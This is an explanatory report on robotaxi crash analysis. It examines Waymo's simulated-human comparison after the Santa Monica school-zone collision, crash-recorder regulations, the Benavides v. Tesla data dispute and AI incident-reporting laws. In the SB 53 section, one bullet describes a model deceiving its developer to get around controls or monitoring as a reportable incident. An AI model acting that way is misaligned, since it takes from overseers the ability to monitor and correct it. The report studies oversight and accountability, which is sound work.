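| Maximum braking | 8.3 m/s² | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |
| Time to reach maximum braking | 0.28 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
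| Steering | best of braking alone, left swerve or right swerve | none |
| Speed before the conflict | the automated car's own | the automated car's own |

At 17 mph, the Regulation 157 driver covers 8.7 metres before the brakes act. If the girl came into view closer than that, this driver would have hit her at the full 17 mph. Waymo therefore chose the harder of the two models to beat. However, the regulation's driver was never meant for a street outside a school. Scanlon and colleagues object to any fixed response time because it doesn't change with the urgency of the situation.

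The last row of the table matters most in Santa Monica. Both models test how competently a driver reacts, but not how carefully the driver was driving beforehand, even though the regulation's phrase also includes "careful".

### What the 14 mph figure implies

Waymo gave only three speeds, but combining them with NIEON's braking values allows a rough reconstruction. If the modelled human only brakes, slowing from 17 mph to 14 takes 0.3 seconds and 2.1 metres. A car that brakes in the same way and hits the girl at 6 mph must start braking 4.1 metres before impact. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2-metre difference in a quarter of a second. So if Waymo's car braked about as hard as the modelled human, responding a quarter of a second sooner explains the whole difference between impact speeds of 14 mph and 6.

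That advantage is plausible for a computer, but the estimated impact speed for the human driver depends heavily on the assumed response time. If the modelled driver had responded a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would have been between 11 and 12 mph, and if a tenth of a second later, nearly 16 mph. About 0.3 seconds sooner, the driver would have stopped before reaching her. Attentive people's response times differ by more than a tenth of a second, but Scanlon and colleagues' version of the model uses a single estimate, and Waymo gave one speed for the human driver without a range.

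### The speed before the girl appeared

In Waymo's comparison, the human takes over a car already doing 17 mph beside the queue and only has to react. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that NIEON uses the automated car's movements before the conflict, including its speed, and leaves out "managing occlusions", which means driving carefully past places that could hide someone. They warn readers to treat the comparison only as a test of how the car responded once a conflict had emerged. Waymo's public statement did not include that warning.

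One of the Chandler crashes shows how the inherited speed can affect the comparison. The real driver was travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned left across the road. The modelled human was supposed to be an ideal driver, but it had a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the real one because it inherited the speed of Waymo's software, which was driving at the limit.

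The model's treatment of surprise raises a similar difficulty. Engström and colleagues stress that a response depends on what the driver expected, and their annotators start from normal behaviour. At 8:30 in the morning outside a school, with parents queuing to drop off children, a careful driver may well expect a child to step out. A driver who expected this would slow down before anything surprising happened.

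Only a little less speed would have been enough. For a car that brakes at a constant rate, the distance needed to slow from 17 mph to 6 is the distance needed to stop from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

This holds for any constant braking rate. If the girl had come into view at the same distance, Waymo's car would have stopped short of her from about 16 mph. It could have stopped from a slightly higher speed too, because a slower car also covers less ground before its brakes act. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, it would not have hit her.

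The same calculation works for the modelled human driver. If this driver takes one second to respond, the 14 mph impact implies that the girl came into view about 9.7 metres ahead. The table shows how this driver would have fared at other speeds.

| Attentive human's speed on approach | Speed on hitting the girl |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | just under 20 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 7 mph |
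| 14 mph | stops in time |

Waymo's car hit her at just under 6 mph, so an attentive human who approached at 15 mph would have done about as well, and one at 14 mph would have done better. Waymo has not said what response time its model used. Assuming 0.75 seconds instead changes the impact speed for the 15 mph approach to 8 mph, and assuming 1.5 seconds changes it to 3 mph, but the pattern stays the same.

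The table also leaves out the girl's movement. She came from the left of the car, which hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path. A slower car might have missed her without stopping.

This shows that the choice of approach speed affects the result at least as much as the reaction that Waymo compared. It doesn't prove that 17 mph was careless, because at any speed a child could appear too close to avoid, as with the child behind the van.

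NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation on 28 January, addresses this choice. NHTSA set out to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians present. It also planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to posted limits, and what the car did after the impact.

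The car's speed inside the 15 mph zone is part of that question. At 17 mph, a car covers 40 feet (12.2 metres) in 1.6 seconds. If the girl came into view 9.7 metres ahead, the car was less than 3 metres past the end of the zone at that moment. Either it had just sped up or it had already been going faster than 15 mph inside the zone. The NTSB's preliminary account gives only the 17 mph figure, so it doesn't show which.

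NHTSA wrote that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The NTSB, which had the video, described a queue of cars at a stop sign rather than double-parked vehicles. A queue outside a school at that hour is, if anything, a clearer warning than double parking, because parents may let children out of any car in it.

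### Waymo's best reply

Waymo can answer that its car was already driving cautiously, at 8 mph below the speed limit. Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the limit while many humans in school zones don't, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. The table supports his point about speed, because on the same assumptions an attentive driver at the legal 25 mph would have hit the girl before the brakes acted. If typical drivers pass that school at more than 17 mph, modelling the human at Waymo's speed makes human drivers look better than they are.

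Scanlon and colleagues also had a good reason to fix the speed. If the human and the software start from the same position at the same speed, any difference in the result must come from how they react.

On the wider question, Waymo reports on its safety data site that its cars have fewer crashes causing injuries than human drivers on comparable streets. Crash rates reflect everything a car does, including how fast it approaches a hazard, so they avoid the main weakness of the NIEON comparison. But an average over millions of miles can't show whether the car drove carefully past this queue.

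This reply is a good answer to the claim that an ordinary driver would have done better, but it is less convincing if the comparison is with a careful driver, who might have passed the queue at 12 mph. A speed within the posted limit can also be too fast, because California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions.

Waymo's own research makes its silence about speed harder to defend. In Chandler, its software prevented 20 crashes without any urgent manoeuvre and 12 by emergency braking and swerving. In its 2022 post, Waymo highlighted the benefits of slowing down early, but the comparison it published after Santa Monica could not measure them.

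Local reaction was split between the two sides of this argument. In Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, Leonora Camner, a parent who spoke for a street-safety group, said distracted and speeding human drivers were the bigger threat to children. She mentioned Waymo's consistent speeds and quick reactions as possible benefits. The Teamsters union, which said it also had jobs to protect, called for California to suspend the company's permit.

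### What outsiders could check

Waymo has published details of its method, including when NIEON's response time starts, how hard the model brakes and how it performed in Chandler. Waymo's statement about the crash gave the three speeds and a short description.

The statement left out the inputs needed to rerun the comparison: when the girl first became visible and how far away she was, the model's response time, which manoeuvre the modelled human made, and the car's speed and braking from second to second. It also came without video. Wessling (2026), in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*, pointed out that this made the 14 mph claim difficult to verify. Riggs, though sympathetic to Waymo on speed, told KQED that the company had not been very transparent about sharing data recently.

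The NTSB's preliminary account confirms Waymo's description of the 17 mph approach, the braking, the almost immediate stop and the call to 911. It gives no impact speed, so the figure of under 6 mph still comes only from Waymo. That figure is believable, because a car that stops almost immediately after contact must have been moving slowly when it hit. The 14 mph figure for an attentive human driver cannot be checked this way, because nothing at the scene could show what a hypothetical driver would have done.

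A better comparison would use the speeds at which careful drivers pass that school at drop-off time. Someone could measure those speeds and run the model from each one. Waymo could have published the resulting range, or at least said beside the 14 mph figure that the comparison assumed the human driver was going as fast as its car.

### Newer ways to judge caution

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD ("Reference Driver"), a successor to NIEON. It simulates a person who keeps updating beliefs about what others will do and picks a manoeuvre accordingly. Waymo says that ReD, unlike NIEON, can also show how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids getting into a conflict. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the underlying research, a collaboration between Waymo and Delft University of Technology.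 Waymo released the research code under a licence for non-commercial use, so academics can test it.

It is still unclear how well ReD would handle a queue outside a school. In the model's theory, an action is valuable partly for the information it gives the driver, which is a reason to slow down and look past a parked car. But an earlier version of the research, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), reports that the value of information had no significant effect on the modelled drivers' choices in that study. Waymo's announcement also doesn't include a new model run of the Santa Monica crash.

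*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes training driving software with examples from a rule-based expert. Before the expert reaches an object that might hide a pedestrian, it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², to 4 metres per second (about 9 mph). The paper pairs each scene in which a pedestrian emerges with one in which nobody does, and the expert slows down in both. NIEON leaves out this kind of slowing, which happens before the expert has detected anyone.

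By that rule, Waymo's car was going almost twice as fast as it should have been. But the researchers chose 9 mph as a target for training, and nobody has shown that careful drivers slow down that much. A regulator would need better grounds before holding a company to that speed.

A separate test program scores how cautiously software drives as well as whether it crashes. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe met a pedestrian at a crosswalk 150 times and never hit one. The researchers still judged that it braked too little in 27 per cent of the runs, based on the braking needed to stop 0.75 metres short. In 99 runs, it left a gap of five seconds or more between the pedestrian and the car, which they rated as extremely conservative. A count of collisions would miss that the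 same software can be too bold in one respect and too timid in another. But the braking score is calculated from the car's speed when it begins to brake, so it has the same limitation as Waymo's comparison.

### The federal investigations

The NTSB released its preliminary account on 3 March 2026 without naming a probable cause, and it was still investigating all aspects of the crash. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result from its own preliminary evaluation by early December. That evaluation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of Waymo's driving system, so a finding about caution near schools could affect many more cars than the one in the crash.

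Both agencies have also been investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, which is a separate matter from the Santa Monica incident. On 9 November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behavior around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The NTSB already has footage from the car and the school, which should show when the girl came into view. If its final report gives that time and the car's speed as it approached the queue, outsiders can rerun Waymo's comparison and try it with a slower driver.

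## Crash recorders: what vehicles must store and who can read it

An outsider needs to know how fast the car was going and when the girl came into view to rerun Waymo's Santa Monica comparison. Two kinds of recorder might store this. An *event data recorder* (EDR) saves a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash, and nearly every new car has one. A *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD) logs when an automated system was driving, when it asked a human to take over, and similar events. Regulators have rewritten the rules for both since 2024, but a car can comply with most of these rules and store almost nothing about why its software acted as it did.

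### How an event data recorder works

An EDR is usually part of the computer that fires the airbags. While the car is moving, the EDR holds the last few seconds of readings in temporary memory and keeps overwriting the oldest, so no readings remain after an ordinary trip. If the sensors register a crash, the recorder copies those readings into permanent memory and adds readings from the crash itself. A crash can cut the car's power, so the recorder needs enough reserve charge to finish copying.

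The international rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021). UNECE is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, the parent body of the World Forum that writes vehicle rules. An EDR has to save a record in any of these cases:

- The car's speed, forwards or sideways, changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.
- An airbag or another single-use restraint fires.
- The car activates a device that protects people outside it, such as a bonnet that springs up under a pedestrian.

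The recorder must have room for at least three events. When an airbag fires, the recorder locks the record so that a later impact can't overwrite it. Records of lighter crashes stay unlocked, and newer records may replace them.

A record includes the car's speed, how far the driver pressed the accelerator, whether the brake pedal was down, and when each airbag fired. The regulation leaves out sound, video, location, the driver's identity, the vehicle's identification number, and the date and time. This protects privacy, but an investigator who has only the file can't tell which crash it describes, so someone has to document which car it came from.

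### The American rule and its delay

The US rule, 49 CFR Part 563, uses a similar trigger, but it sets standards only for cars that have an EDR and doesn't require manufacturers to fit one. The version NHTSA adopted in 2006 required 5 seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, so the recorder will store about 200 readings of each quantity instead of about 10. A car at 44 mph, the speed of Uber's car as it approached Elaine Herzberg, travels almost 10 metres between readings at the old rate and about 2 metres at the new one.

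The longer window matters because drivers often make the decisive mistake early. NHTSA expects 20 seconds to cover up to 95 per cent of the stages of crossing a junction, including when a driver rolls through a stop sign or runs a red light. The faster rate can also record when a driver briefly presses the wrong pedal.

Manufacturers originally had until September 2027 to comply. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) moved the first deadline to 1 September 2028, when 25 per cent of a large manufacturer's new vehicles with EDRs must meet the standard. The share rises each year to 100 per cent in September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers. A car built at the end of 2026 may therefore still store only five seconds of pre-crash data.

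Manufacturers argued that longer recordings need more memory and more reserve power, and that they would have to redesign cars halfway through a model's life. Their trade association added that some companies might switch recorders off until they could redesign them. The rule applies only to cars with a working EDR, a weakness that lets manufacturers avoid it by recording nothing, so NHTSA took this risk seriously. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the changes needed only a little memory and minor software work. NHTSA estimates the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, which makes the threat to disable recorders look out of proportion, although that figure doesn't include the disruption of an early redesign.

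Part 563 also requires manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others can read them only under certain exceptions, such as a court order, the owner's consent or a federal safety investigation. Congress was thinking of private motorists, whom the data might incriminate. But a robotaxi's owner is usually a company, so a pedestrian hit by one needs the company's consent or another exception to read the data.

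### The European rules

Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022), the European Union has required EDRs in new models of car and van since July 2022 and in all newly registered cars and vans since July 2024. The recorders must meet UN Regulation 160 and some additional conditions. An investigator reads the data through the car's diagnostic port or, if the crash has destroyed the port, directly from the recorder. The car must not make the data available wirelessly or together with anything that identifies a person.

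The first European recorders had to store 41 kinds of data. According to EUDARTS Group's *EDR in Europe*, a further 23 became compulsory for all newly registered cars on 7 July 2026. The additions include the status of automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and some automatic steering functions. An investigator can now use a new European car's recorder to see which of these functions were on, as well as what the driver did with the pedals.

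Anonymity was the most disputed part. EUDARTS Group reports that early drafts restricted storage of the last digits of the vehicle's identification number, and that crash investigators worried that they couldn't interpret data without tying it to a particular vehicle. As a compromise, the final rules require the report to give the exact version of the car and its safety systems, but to exclude anything that could identify the driver.

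The UN rules are still changing. In March 2026, the working group on recorders chose ten readings a second instead of two for its next amendment, despite industry objections about the burden, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group aims to finish that amendment in March 2027.

### Why a recorder can miss a struck pedestrian

An EDR may save nothing when a car hits someone on foot, because a person is so much lighter than a car. Suppose a car of mass M, travelling at speed v, hits a pedestrian of mass m and carries them along at its own speed. By conservation of momentum, the impact slows the car by

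Δv = v × m/(M + m)

Hitting a 70 kg adult slows a 2,000 kg car travelling at 50 km/h by 1.7 km/h, far below the 8 km/h change that triggers the recorder. The car would have to be going about 237 km/h for the impact alone to trigger it.

Hard braking doesn't make up the difference. At 9 metres per second squared, about the most police measured for the Volvo in Tempe, braking removes 4.9 km/h in 150 milliseconds, which brings the total with the impact to 6.6 km/h.

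*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a summary of work for the British government, likewise warns that collisions with pedestrians or cyclists may not trigger an EDR. It says EDRs typically record only crashes severe enough to deploy airbags. The rule is somewhat broader, since it requires recording at a speed change of 8 km/h, which is often too small to deploy an airbag, but hitting a pedestrian may not change the vehicle's speed even that much.

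The UN trigger for pop-up bonnets and similar devices helps only if the car has such a device, which the regulation doesn't require. The American definition of an event includes no equivalent trigger. Manufacturers may record more than the minimum, and the Volvo in Tempe did store the seconds around its crash, but the rules don't guarantee such a record. In Santa Monica, whether the car had been speeding inside the school zone depends on its speed a second or two before the girl appeared. A standard EDR would have held that speed in temporary memory and overwritten it after so light an impact, leaving it only in Waymo's own logs.

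### Recorders for automated driving

The main purpose of the DSSAD is to show whether a person or a computer was driving, which an EDR was never meant to do. UN Regulation 157, the motorway lane-keeping rule, requires a car to log each time the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a date and time and, where relevant, a reason. The log is long but lacks detail. It might show that the system was driving, issued a takeover request at 14:31:05 and handed over control four seconds later, but not what was on the road.

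This is enough to establish whether the automated system was in control, which matters in court. Chen and Hynd explain that in Great Britain, a log confirming that it was would make the company behind the system legally liable, rather than the person in the car.

The World Forum approved a global regulation on fully automated driving, number 185, in June 2026, and UN News expected it to come into force about a month later. It requires a DSSAD in every vehicle it covers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the drafters' guidance, the system logs time-stamped events, such as leaving the conditions it was built for, and stores continuous motion and sensor data around a collision or other trigger. The working group agreed on a definition of "detected objects" in February, and it also agreed to require visual images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after. These would show an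 investigator roughly what was in view of the car's cameras, which neither an EDR nor a Regulation 157 log can do.

Most respondents to ITU's survey on the Molly problem wanted cars to record near misses, but whether cars must do so remains unsettled. The working group left the question to a second phase, and in March it was still trying to clarify what counts as a near miss.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a parallel draft text, describes safeguards against tampering, standard formats and a requirement that manufacturers supply the information needed to interpret the data. GlobalAutoRegs describes guidance under which anyone entitled to the data can retrieve them through an interface that follows a public standard, whether they are stored "on or off the vehicle". A manufacturer may therefore keep the data on its own servers.

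None of this automatically binds the United States, where all three robotaxi crashes happened. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. In its 2026 rule, NHTSA declined a request to adopt an engineering standard for DSSADs, saying the request was outside the proposal's scope and that Congress had asked only about how long EDRs should record.

California's Vehicle Code requires an autonomous vehicle to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision with a vehicle, object or person. The company must preserve the data for three years. The rule sets no minimum force, so it covers a pedestrian collision too light to trigger an event data recorder (EDR).

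The table compares what the EDR and the two versions of the DSSAD can answer.

| Question after a crash | EDR | DSSAD, Regulation 157 | DSSAD, Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast was the car going? | Yes, if the crash triggers a recording | No | Yes, around a trigger |
| Did it brake? | Shows whether the brake pedal was pressed | Only whether an emergency manoeuvre began | Yes, around a trigger |
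| Was a person or the system driving? | Usually not; new EU cars record some assistance functions | Yes | Yes |
| Had the system asked for a takeover? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What had the system detected? | No | No | Partly, through detected objects and images |
| What did it predict that others would do? | No | No | Not in the summary of the guidance |
| Which manoeuvres did it reject, and why? | No | No | Not in the summary of the guidance |

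The information that explained the Tempe crash falls in the last three rows of the table, and investigators got it from Uber's logs. A standard EDR and a Regulation 157 log would have shown that the car was driving itself and slowing slightly before it hit Herzberg.

### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed a recorder to cover those last rows. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), they argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously log sensor data and relevant internal state. They call the box ethical, though it makes no ethical choices itself, because they think people can't establish responsibility for an accident without finding out how and why it happened.

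In 2022, Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published a first draft of an open standard for the ethical black box, for discussion. It covers *social robots*, which work among people in places such as homes and schools. The box can be a separate device or software, and it securely stores sensor data, motor commands and the robot's control decisions. No law requires manufacturers to follow the standard.

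A recorder is of little use without people who know how to investigate with it. In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2021), Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues set out a procedure and planned to test it on staged accidents, with volunteers playing the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. In one scenario, a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders aimlessly. The robot should have called for help when she stopped moving, but it didn't. The log could help investigators determine whether a sensor missed her fall, the software misclassified her as asleep, or the call failed because the internet connection was down.

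Staged accidents are a good test of whether a log contains enough information to identify a cause the organisers already know. They are weaker evidence about real investigations, because no company involved risks losing a lawsuit or a permit.

Deciding what to store is harder for the care robot than for a car. Eight cameras that each produce 10 megabits of compressed video per second would fill 36 gigabytes in an hour. A car can use a rolling buffer and save only the 20 seconds before a collision, about 200 megabytes. When a robot fails to call for help, there is no collision to trigger a save, so it needs a continuous log. This is practical if the log stores decisions and a few sensor readings and leaves out most of the video.

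Leaving out the video would also reduce the privacy problem. A recorder in someone's home records the person it is supposed to help, along with visitors who never agreed to it, and a car's cameras record everyone in the street. But, as in Molly's case, a log of detections alone would leave out anyone the software missed. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt raw images and delete them after a short time unless someone reports harm.

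Manufacturers may object that a log of decisions would reveal how their software works. This is a good reason not to publish the log, but it doesn't justify withholding it from an investigator. Uber gave its logs to the NTSB, which published a second-by-second explanation of the crash without publishing Uber's code.

A crash recorder can store a decision only if the driving software represents it in a readable form. Uber's software assigned Herzberg a class and a predicted path, so the company's engineers could log both. Some newer driving software uses one large neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. It may never produce a list of rejected manoeuvres, and an investigator could not work out from a log of its internal numbers why it failed to brake.

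### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

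Tesla said McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding with his eyes off the road and his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. After the trial, the company stated that "no car in 2019, and none today, would have prevented this crash". Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash* reported that Tesla also accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of inventing a story that blamed the car when the driver had accepted responsibility "from day one".

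The explanation makes one claim about the driver and another about the car, and they need different evidence. An EDR stores speed, accelerator position and braking, so it can support the claim about the driver. The claim about the car depends on what Autopilot had detected and when. At 62 mph, a car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 55 metres to stop, so it has to start braking about two seconds before it would reach the obstacle at that speed. Checking whether Autopilot could have braked or warned McGee by then requires the camera footage and the software's logs.

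The Model S had recorded both. According to evidence at the trial, the car sent a bundle of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the impact and then deleted its own copy. Police and the plaintiffs asked for the data over several years. A police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data.

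The plaintiffs then hired a hacker known online as greentheonly to examine a chip from the car, the Washington Post reported in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash. Then a hacker found it* (2025). He found the data still on the chip despite the deletion. Tesla then acknowledged in court that the data had been on its own servers all along. One of its lawyers, Joel Smith, told the newspaper that the company had been clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything. He said Tesla had not thought it had the data and was glad to find them because they were so helpful.

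The recovered file supported Tesla's claim that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, but the plaintiffs' experts also used it to show that Autopilot was steering, that McGee received no warning to take over immediately, and that Tesla's map marked the area as one where automatic steering should be restricted. Without the file, jurors would have had much better evidence about the driver's conduct than about the car's.

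They also heard how Tesla had described Autopilot before the crash. The judge's pre-trial opinion mentions a 2016 promotional video with the caption "The car is driving itself", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. The footage later turned out to be staged. A company that advertises its system this way will find it harder to persuade people after a crash that only the driver's conduct matters.

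On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis from the defence's side, called it the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death linked to Autopilot. The jurors had to judge the car's design and Tesla's warnings, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the company deliberately hid the data.

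Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending after a round of supporting briefs in July. In one brief, summarised in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a coalition of business groups argues that the verdict would oblige manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also asked the court to reverse the judgment. Florida's attorney general also filed arguments that overlap with a failed state bill to limit manufacturers' liability, according to Electrek.

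### Who holds the record

Once the Model S had deleted its copy, the people suing Tesla depended on the company to search its servers and report honestly what it found. Even if Smith is right that nobody hid anything, a mistake by Tesla's staff had the same effect on the plaintiffs as a lie. They learned the truth only because the deleted file happened to survive on a chip and they could pay someone skilled enough to find it.

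If only the party under scrutiny holds a record, it is weak evidence for everyone else, even when it favours that party. If Tesla had produced a server file that cleared Autopilot, the plaintiffs could reasonably have asked whether it was complete. A second copy lets others check the record, as the Volvo's own modules let them check Uber's speed figures in Tempe.

Giving the only copy to the vehicle's owner would not solve the problem. McGee had his own reasons to prefer some data to others, and the owner of a robotaxi is often the company that built its software. Outsiders can tamper with the data too. In comments to NHTSA, a group from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers warned that someone could delete crash data through a car's diagnostic port. It proposed locking the data with encrypted keys for the owner and others with a legal right to access. Such locks protect the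 record in the car but not a copy on the manufacturer's servers.

As a cheap safeguard, the car could send a regulator a *cryptographic hash* of the file straight after a crash. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. The regulator could not reconstruct any footage or trade secrets from the hash, but the company could not plausibly deny that the file had existed, and anyone who later received the file could check that nobody had altered it. The company could still refuse to hand over the file, so a court or an investigator would need the power to demand it. The hash also would not help investigators recover data that the car never recorded.

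## Duties to report incidents to authorities

A regulator can't demand records of a crash it doesn't know about. Before 2021, NHTSA learned of automated car crashes from news stories, the police or companies that chose to report them, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). It now relies mainly on *incident reports*, which are notices of harmful events that companies send to an authority. Some laws require a report after any serious injury, while others let the company first judge whether its system caused the harm. Under the latter, a company that considers a harm unavoidable may decide it has nothing to report.

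### Three reporting laws

In the United States, the main reporting rule for robotaxis is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). NHTSA first issued the order in 2021 and last amended it in April 2025. It requires named manufacturers and operators, currently 106, to report certain crashes of vehicles with an automated driving system. They must also report some crashes of cars with *Level 2* driver assistance, the category that includes Tesla's Autopilot.

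The reporting duty in Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act applies to providers of *high-risk* AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if the Act lists its use as high-risk, as it does for many uses in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

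- a death or injury that results from someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident of certain types
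- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The table gives the AI Act's deadlines as the EU adopted them in 2024.

| | US Standing General Order | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A crash with the system on, plus a listed outcome such as a death or a hospital visit | An incident or malfunction of the system that leads, directly or indirectly, to a listed harm | One of four kinds of critical safety incident |
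| Deadline | 5 days; the middle of the next month for lesser crashes | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Content | A standard form and a narrative | A template, still in draft | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally |
| Recipient | NHTSA | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | California's Office of Emergency Services |
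| Publicity | Monthly publication, with redactions | No general duty to publish | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| Covers road vehicles? | Yes | Mostly not | Hardly ever |
| In force | Since 2021; this version since June 2025 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since January 2026 |
| Must a company report a harm it calls unavoidable? | Yes | Yes, if a causal link is reasonably likely | Yes, if it fits one of the four kinds |

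The AI Act exempts cars from nearly all of its provisions. Article 2(2) of the amended Act applies this exemption to products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's rules on approving motor vehicles (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A robotaxi crash in Europe would therefore come under vehicle-approval rules, which have their own reporting duties for manufacturers. Article 73 could still apply to traffic-management software, because the Act lists safety components of road-traffic management as high-risk.

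SB 53 is even less likely to cover a crash. It would apply to a collision such as the one in Santa Monica only if the robotaxi's driving software were a frontier model and the collision resulted from a loss of control.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has not yet taken effect. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that postponed it came into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons for the delay. Reporting now starts on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central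 bank.

The Commission's guidance is also late. Article 73 required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft in September, and Latvijas Banka's page still lists it as a draft. The draft explains what counts as a serious incident, how to assess causation, and when a provider "becomes aware" of an incident, which starts the reporting period.

### Who decides whether a harm counts

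Under NHTSA's order, the outcome of a crash determines whether a company must report it. If an automated car hits a pedestrian, the company has to report the crash even if it is certain that no driver could have stopped, though it can argue in the report that the crash was unavoidable. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that the agency defined "crash" broadly and objectively so that companies would make fewer subjective judgments about what qualifies.

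When a company must report only harm that its AI system caused, the company has to judge whether the system was the cause. Suppose two people call for an ambulance at the same moment and only one ambulance is free. Dispatch software, which the AI Act lists as high-risk, ranks the calls, and the person who has to wait dies. This is a forced-choice harm, because someone would have had to wait under any ranking. The software's provider could conclude that a heart attack and a shortage of ambulances, not its software, caused the death.

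That conclusion is harder to defend under the Act, because a serious incident includes one that leads to a death only "indirectly", and a provider has to report it as soon as a causal link is reasonably likely. If the software misjudged the symptoms, the death is clearly reportable. But if the provider wrongly decides there was no link, the authority may never find out that there was anything to check.

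A trigger based on a breach or a defect lets even more harms go unreported. Under Article 73, an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident. If a provider of a listed high-risk system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, this is the only kind of incident it must report under Article 73. Such a provider must conclude that someone broke the law before it reports anything under the article, and few companies will quickly reach that conclusion about themselves.

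American car makers have long had a similar duty to tell NHTSA about safety defects, but a company that believes its car did everything possible will see no defect to report. NHTSA's older early-warning rules required reports of some deaths and injuries, but only after a third party had alleged a defect. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) points out that these reports were also due only once a quarter and did not identify cars with automated systems.

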